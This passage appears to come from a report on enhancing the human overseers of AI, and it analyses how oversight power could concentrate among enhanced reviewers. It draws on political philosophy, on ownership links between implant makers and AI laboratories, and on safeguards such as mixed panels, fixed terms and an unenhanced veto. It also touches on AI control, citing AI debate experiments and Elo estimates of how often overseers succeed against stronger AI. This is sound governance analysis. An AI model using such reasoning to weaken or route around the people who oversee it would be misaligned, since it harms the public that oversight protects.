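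Jefferson and colleagues argue that if only political leaders were enhanced, voters would still have to watch for corruption, which is itself mentally demanding. They also cite evidence that voters may be put off by candidates more than about 20 IQ points above them. The public might likewise distrust strongly enhanced overseers whose reasons it couldn't follow.

People affected by the AI should have seats on the committee that allocates the treatment, and should help decide which faults count as serious. If treated reviewers find more security flaws but no more wrongly refused benefit claims, families who claim benefits gain little. Their representatives could then ask the committee to treat reviewers who check benefit decisions next.

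## How oversight power could gather among the enhanced

A committee can allocate the first forty places fairly and still lose control of the programme a few years later. Each step towards this can look sensible to the people who take it, so the loss can happen without a plot.

### From better judgement to control

Suppose the international oversight body has treated forty reviewers with a method that works very well.

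1. The treated reviewers judge better. When they disagree with untreated colleagues, they turn out to be right 80 times in 100.
2. Their reasons become harder to check. A treated reviewer sees in an afternoon why a model is unsafe, and a colleague needs a month to follow the explanation.
3. The colleagues leave decisions to them. Someone who can't tell which 20 disputes the treated reviewers have got wrong will be right most often by always giving way. Everyone still votes, but the votes only confirm what the treated reviewers have decided.
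4. The treated reviewers choose who is enhanced next, because they seem the best judges of ability.

The first step is what the programme is meant to achieve. The trouble starts with the third step, when people stop pursuing disagreements and so no longer find out who was right. The treated reviewers could then go from being right in 80 percent of disagreements to 60 percent without anyone noticing.

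The body can test for each step, but most results also have an innocent explanation.

| Step | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Better judgement | Treated reviewers find more planted faults than untreated ones | More practice, or access to more files |
| Reasons nobody can check | Untreated reviewers can't tell a sound argument from one with a planted error | Bad writing, which an editor could fix |
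| Decisions left to them | Untreated reviewers approve wrong recommendations that the body has planted | Too little time to read |
| Choosing successors | Applicants who have disagreed with treated reviewers get fewer places than equally qualified ones who haven't | Chance, if there are few applicants |

For the second test, the body could show untreated reviewers 40 pairs of arguments and ask them to pick the sound one in each pair. People who guess will get 20 right on average and will get 27 or more only about 2 percent of the time, so a score that high is good evidence that untreated reviewers can still follow the reasoning. A treated person has to write the flawed arguments, because a flaw an untreated author invents may be too easy to spot.

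For the third step, counting how often colleagues overrule the treated reviewers isn't enough, because that number would also fall if the treated reviewers made fewer mistakes.

### The public's version of the overseer's problem

Ordinary people would then have the same problem with enhanced overseers that overseers have with AI. They would have to accept or reject verdicts they couldn't work out for themselves, and the overseers might be able to talk them into accepting a wrong one.

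Some of the same remedies apply. For example, two enhanced reviewers could debate before an unenhanced judge, although judges of AI debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments were still wrong about 40% of the time.

Enhanced people are easier to trust than an AI because they have human motives and a court can punish them. But they are harder to check in some ways. A laboratory can run a model through the same test a thousand times or retrain it, but can't do either to an enhanced reviewer, who also has a right to keep brain data private.

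The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how much trustworthiness the public could give up for a more able overseer and still benefit. An ordinary overseer succeeds 9.1 percent of the time against an AI rated 400 points higher. An enhanced overseer rated halfway between them would succeed 24 percent of the time, but the public benefits only if the overseer also acts in the public's interest. If the enhanced overseer were only 38 percent as likely to do so as the ordinary one, the benefit would disappear, because 38 percent of 24 is 9.1.

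With a gain of only 50 points, to 11.8 percent, the benefit disappears if the enhanced overseer is 77 percent as likely to act for the public as an unenhanced one. A modest treatment is therefore not worth a noticeable loss of control over overseers. Both thresholds are too generous because they rest on the assumption that an overseer who betrays the public does no more harm than one who fails, and someone who takes control of a powerful AI could do far more.

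### Equal rights for unequal minds

The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked in a 2009 chapter whether equal civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal minds. Societies restrict the liberties of some people with severe intellectual disabilities for their own good, for example by letting someone else manage their money. Adults who can manage their own affairs keep their full rights, even if other people are much more intelligent. But the ability a person needs to do this depends on the society. Someone who copes well on a farm may struggle in a city where daily life involves many contracts and forms. Wikler argues that an enhanced majority could restrict the liberties of ordinary people on the same grounds.

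A liberal can reply that society restricts people's liberties because they can't understand a decision well enough to protect themselves, and that another person's ability to decide better doesn't justify a restriction. Ordinary adults would still understand their own affairs after others were enhanced. This reply works as long as life stays about as complicated as it is now, but it is weaker if enhanced people redesign contracts, laws and workplaces to suit themselves.

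Oversight bodies could make the same change without meaning to. If treated reviewers write safety reports that only they can read, other people will be unable to do the job, which will seem to justify leaving decisions to the treated reviewers. Requiring every report to include an argument that an untreated reviewer can check would slow the treated reviewers down, but other people would still be able to do the job.

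Joseph Roberts argues in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (2018) that people earn a right to be left alone by showing they are competent, and that riskier decisions demand more competence. If overseers had to meet the same standard, the most dangerous AI systems would require the most competence, and ordinary people would lose their say where they have the most at stake. But Roberts is defending people's freedom to run their own lives. Releasing a dangerous model puts other people at risk, and being competent doesn't entitle anyone to impose that risk on them.

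A more radical worry is that enhancement could create beings whose interests count for more than other people's. Allen Buchanan doubts this. He thinks being a person is a threshold, so everyone who has the necessary capacities, such as the ability to act on reasons, has the same moral status, however well they reason. Critics answer that if one threshold separates people from animals, there could be a second above it.

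Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, thinks Buchanan's reply fails but offers another. He argues that even if enhanced beings had a higher moral status, ordinary people might not be worse off overall, because the enhanced might, for example, cure ordinary people's diseases. Such benefits would do little to compensate anyone whom the enhanced were entitled to sacrifice.

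No existing treatment comes close to this. Even for future treatments, Buchanan's view wouldn't settle who should be in charge. Children have the same moral status as adults but can't vote, so enhanced overseers could accept his view and still claim the right to decide.

### Rule by people who know more

Epistocracy is rule by those judged to know more. Jason Brennan defends it in *Against Democracy* (2016) by comparing voters to a jury. He argues that citizens have a right to competent government, just as a defendant has a right to jurors who pay attention to the evidence. He considers giving knowledgeable people extra votes, requiring voters to pass a test, or letting a council of knowledgeable people veto laws.

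Brennan's argument fits AI oversight better than it fits elections. Few people think a random group of citizens should license nuclear reactors, and a bad decision about an AI model could harm people who had no part in it.

David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best doesn't make someone the boss. He argues that authority over others has to rest on reasons acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. John Rawls's idea of "public reason" is similar. As Norbert Paulo explains in a discussion of biotechnology, it holds that a policy is legitimate only if its supporters can give reasons that all citizens could reasonably accept as equals. Enhanced overseers would not meet that standard by saying that they are cleverer than other citizens and can't explain their decisions to them.

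Estlund also warns that knowledgeable people may share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. If nine ordinary reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 90 percent of the time, as often as one enhanced reviewer with 90 percent accuracy. A hundred such enhanced reviewers would do no better than one if they all made the same mistakes. Ordinary reviewers' mistakes overlap too, so in practice it would take more than nine of them to match one enhanced reviewer.

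Estlund's objection has much more force when a decision depends on values than when everyone agrees on the aim, as with finding security flaws. One decision that depends on values is how much risk of disaster to accept for faster medical progress. Enhanced overseers may estimate that risk better than others, but they have no special claim to decide how much is acceptable. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England's committee chooses the interest rate to meet it. An elected body could likewise set the acceptable risk and leave enhanced reviewers to judge which models exceed it.

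### Altruistic people, small steps and a good institution

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger would be manageable if the people enhanced were visibly altruistic, the enhancement was slow and the institution was well designed. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they describe the remaining problem as the ordinary difficulty of getting people to act for those they represent, made worse by the stakes. They think this problem is much easier than controlling an AI with an alien mind.

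The comparison with AI is fair, but the first condition is hard to verify because people who want power have good reason to appear altruistic. Suppose 5 percent of applicants want power, and a selection panel rejects 80 percent of them and 20 percent of everyone else. About 1.3 percent of the people it accepts will still want power, so a group of forty has a 41 percent chance of including at least one such person. Sincere altruists can also be dangerous if they become convinced that they must overrule the public to save it.

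Enhancing people gradually would let others watch for changes in their motives. If each step added 5 IQ points and was followed by two years of observation, a 30-point gain would take 12 years. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that delay because they want AI development halted first. A laboratory that enhances its staff during a race can't count on having 12 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect no large gap in motives or understanding with "modestly smarter humans", which is in tension with their hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein can solve alignment. Such people might seem only modestly smarter to a leading physicist, but the legislators who would have to keep them under control would find them much harder to follow.

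That leaves the institution to provide most of the protection against a concentration of power, and good character can't replace it. The institution has to cope with a member who wants power and with a group whose reasoning outsiders can't follow. The reply is therefore a reason to build the institution, which has to be in place before anyone is enhanced because the enhanced could otherwise design the rules that bind them.

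### Who owns the implants and the models

No implant yet improves a healthy person's thinking, but the companies most likely to sell one already have close ties to AI laboratories.

Elon Musk controls both Neuralink, which according to Vance dates from 2016, and xAI, the laboratory that makes the Grok models. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, and he held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes in May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) described a letter in which investors gave a lower figure, 79 percent of the votes for 42 percent of the shares. They complained that only a vote of Musk's own class of shares could remove him, so his removal would require him to vote against himself.

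SpaceX filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 1 June for its planned stock market listing. The filing left the percentage blank but warned buyers that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026) adds that the charter would let him take for himself any business opportunity offered to SpaceX, and arrange deals between SpaceX and his other interests. If xAI's models became useful for reading brain signals, he would have wide freedom to decide what Neuralink got and at what price.

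Rival laboratories depend on him too. Axios reports that Anthropic has a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for SpaceX's computing power.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, which wants to connect brains to computers with ultrasound and molecules instead of electrodes in brain tissue. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced on 15 January that the company was joining Merge's first funding round, and said Altman was involved "in a personal capacity". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of $252 million for the round and an earlier Financial Times report that Altman wouldn't invest his own money.

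OpenAI didn't disclose its share of the funding. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman* gives the company's value as about $850 million. Even if OpenAI had supplied the whole $252 million, it would own between 23 and 30 percent of Merge, depending on whether that value includes the new money. OpenAI therefore probably doesn't control Merge through its shares, but it has influence because it will help Merge build AI models. It expects brain interfaces to need AI software that interprets what the user intends, so a reviewer who judged OpenAI's models through a Merge device might rely on OpenAI's technology to report the verdict.

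Access to AI models is already unequal, because laboratories can use their newest models for months before outsiders get them. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a laboratory that gets a model six months before its regulator can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long. Enhancing the regulator's staff by 20 percent would close very little of that gap.

### Safeguards and what they cost

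Five safeguards would each interrupt the process at a different point.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent suppliers | An AI company controlling its overseers' implants | Possibly a worse or later device | An AI company buys the supplier |
| Mixed panels of enhanced and unenhanced people | Shared blind spots, and decisions nobody else follows | Slower decisions | Unenhanced members always give way |
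| Published reasons | Errors that outsiders could have caught | Time, and secrets an attacker could use | The reasons persuade without being true |
| Fixed terms | A permanent ruling group | Loss of experienced people | Members choose their successors |
| An unenhanced veto | A release that ordinary people would reject | Delay to safe and useful systems | The panel never uses it |

Independent suppliers exist, though many are small. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Bridge Neurotech, an ultrasound company, had raised a $13.5 million round. Merge raised nearly 19 times as much. China has more competition. *Nearly 600 Million Yuan Raised in Half a Year* (Qian, 2026), a report from the business outlet Yicai, counted 36 Chinese funding deals for brain-computer interfaces in the first half of 2026, worth over 5 billion yuan in total. One company, Neuracle,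 already had the Chinese regulator's approval for an implant. Even a supplier independent of AI laboratories may answer to its government, so an international body should buy from more than one country.

US nuclear regulation offers a precedent for separating the two roles. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then broke it up and gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The equivalent rule for AI would bar a laboratory from owning shares in the company that enhances its overseers or from supplying the software inside their devices.

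Central banks show how to publish reasons without revealing secrets too early. The US Federal Reserve releases minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. An oversight body could publish its conclusion immediately and the details of a security flaw after engineers have fixed it. Jefferson and colleagues list willingness to reason openly with opponents, without manipulating them, among the virtues of a good citizen. Enhancement might improve both reasoning and skill at manipulation, so a second enhanced reviewer should publicly challenge each published argument.

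Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single term of eight years, so they can't shape their decisions to win another. Governments choose their successors, which matters as much as the time limit. Suppose an oversight board has nine seats, six of its members are enhanced, and one seat falls vacant each year. If the board fills its own vacancies, the enhanced majority will have chosen every member within nine years. Outsiders can also cut fixed terms short, as President Trump did in June 2025 when he dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

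A former member also keeps the enhancement after leaving office. That could be useful, because enhanced overseers need critics who can follow their reasoning. Economists outside a central bank can challenge its arguments, and anyone can see whether inflation has risen. An AI oversight body may go years without a result that shows whether it judged well, and nobody outside will be able to challenge its arguments unless some enhanced people work elsewhere. In the earlier example with forty places, giving four to outside critics would mean finding 24 fewer of the 240 extra faults each year. That seems a reasonable sacrifice to hold the other 36 reviewers accountable.

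Wide access to enhancement would produce many more critics. *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*, an article on Chile's debate about brain rights, argues that fair access would dispel fears of an enhanced elite exploiting everyone else. But wide access can't protect the public during the first years, when there isn't enough enhancement for everyone and the early recipients would write the rules.

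The veto is the most demanding safeguard, and it reverses Brennan's council of experts by giving the last word to ordinary people. Suppose 100 models come up for release and 10 are dangerous. An enhanced panel blocks 9 of the dangerous models and approves 86 of the 90 safe ones. An unenhanced panel then has a 50% chance of vetoing the one dangerous model that got through, and it vetoes a tenth of the safe ones. On average, it prevents half a dangerous release and delays about 9 safe ones, or roughly 17 delays for each dangerous release prevented. The veto is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than 17 times as much harm as a delay. That is easy to believe for the most powerful models but doubtful for a spelling checker.

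The veto should apply to releases and not to emergency pauses, because otherwise ordinary people could block a shutdown before they understood the reasons for it. But enhanced overseers could also abuse the power to stop any company's product, so a pause should expire after a fixed time, such as 30 days, unless a mixed panel renews it.

### Power that is already concentrated

Someone could object that it is unfair to single out enhancement, because a few people already control the leading AI companies and their unreleased models, and they gained that control without implants.

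The objection is right about today's treatments. A stimulant that helps a reviewer find two more faults in 100 won't give anyone power over AI, whereas holding a majority of an AI company's votes already does. Published reasons, fixed terms and independent suppliers would be worth having even if nobody were enhanced.

Strong enhancement would be harder to undo. A legislature can force a company to sell a subsidiary, and a court can order it to hand over documents, but neither can remove an ability from someone's mind or make the public understand an argument. Today's owners also depend on large numbers of engineers and safety staff who understand what the company is doing and can refuse or resign. A small enhanced group that did the thinking itself would need fewer such people.

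Enhancement could also spread power, depending on who gets it. Enhancing a laboratory's staff adds to the advantage it already has over its regulators, while enhancing public inspectors reduces that advantage. A proposal for enhancement from a laboratory should therefore have to meet a higher standard than the same proposal from a regulator. Requiring laboratories to let government inspectors use their newest models would be a cheaper first step for a government that worries about concentrated power.
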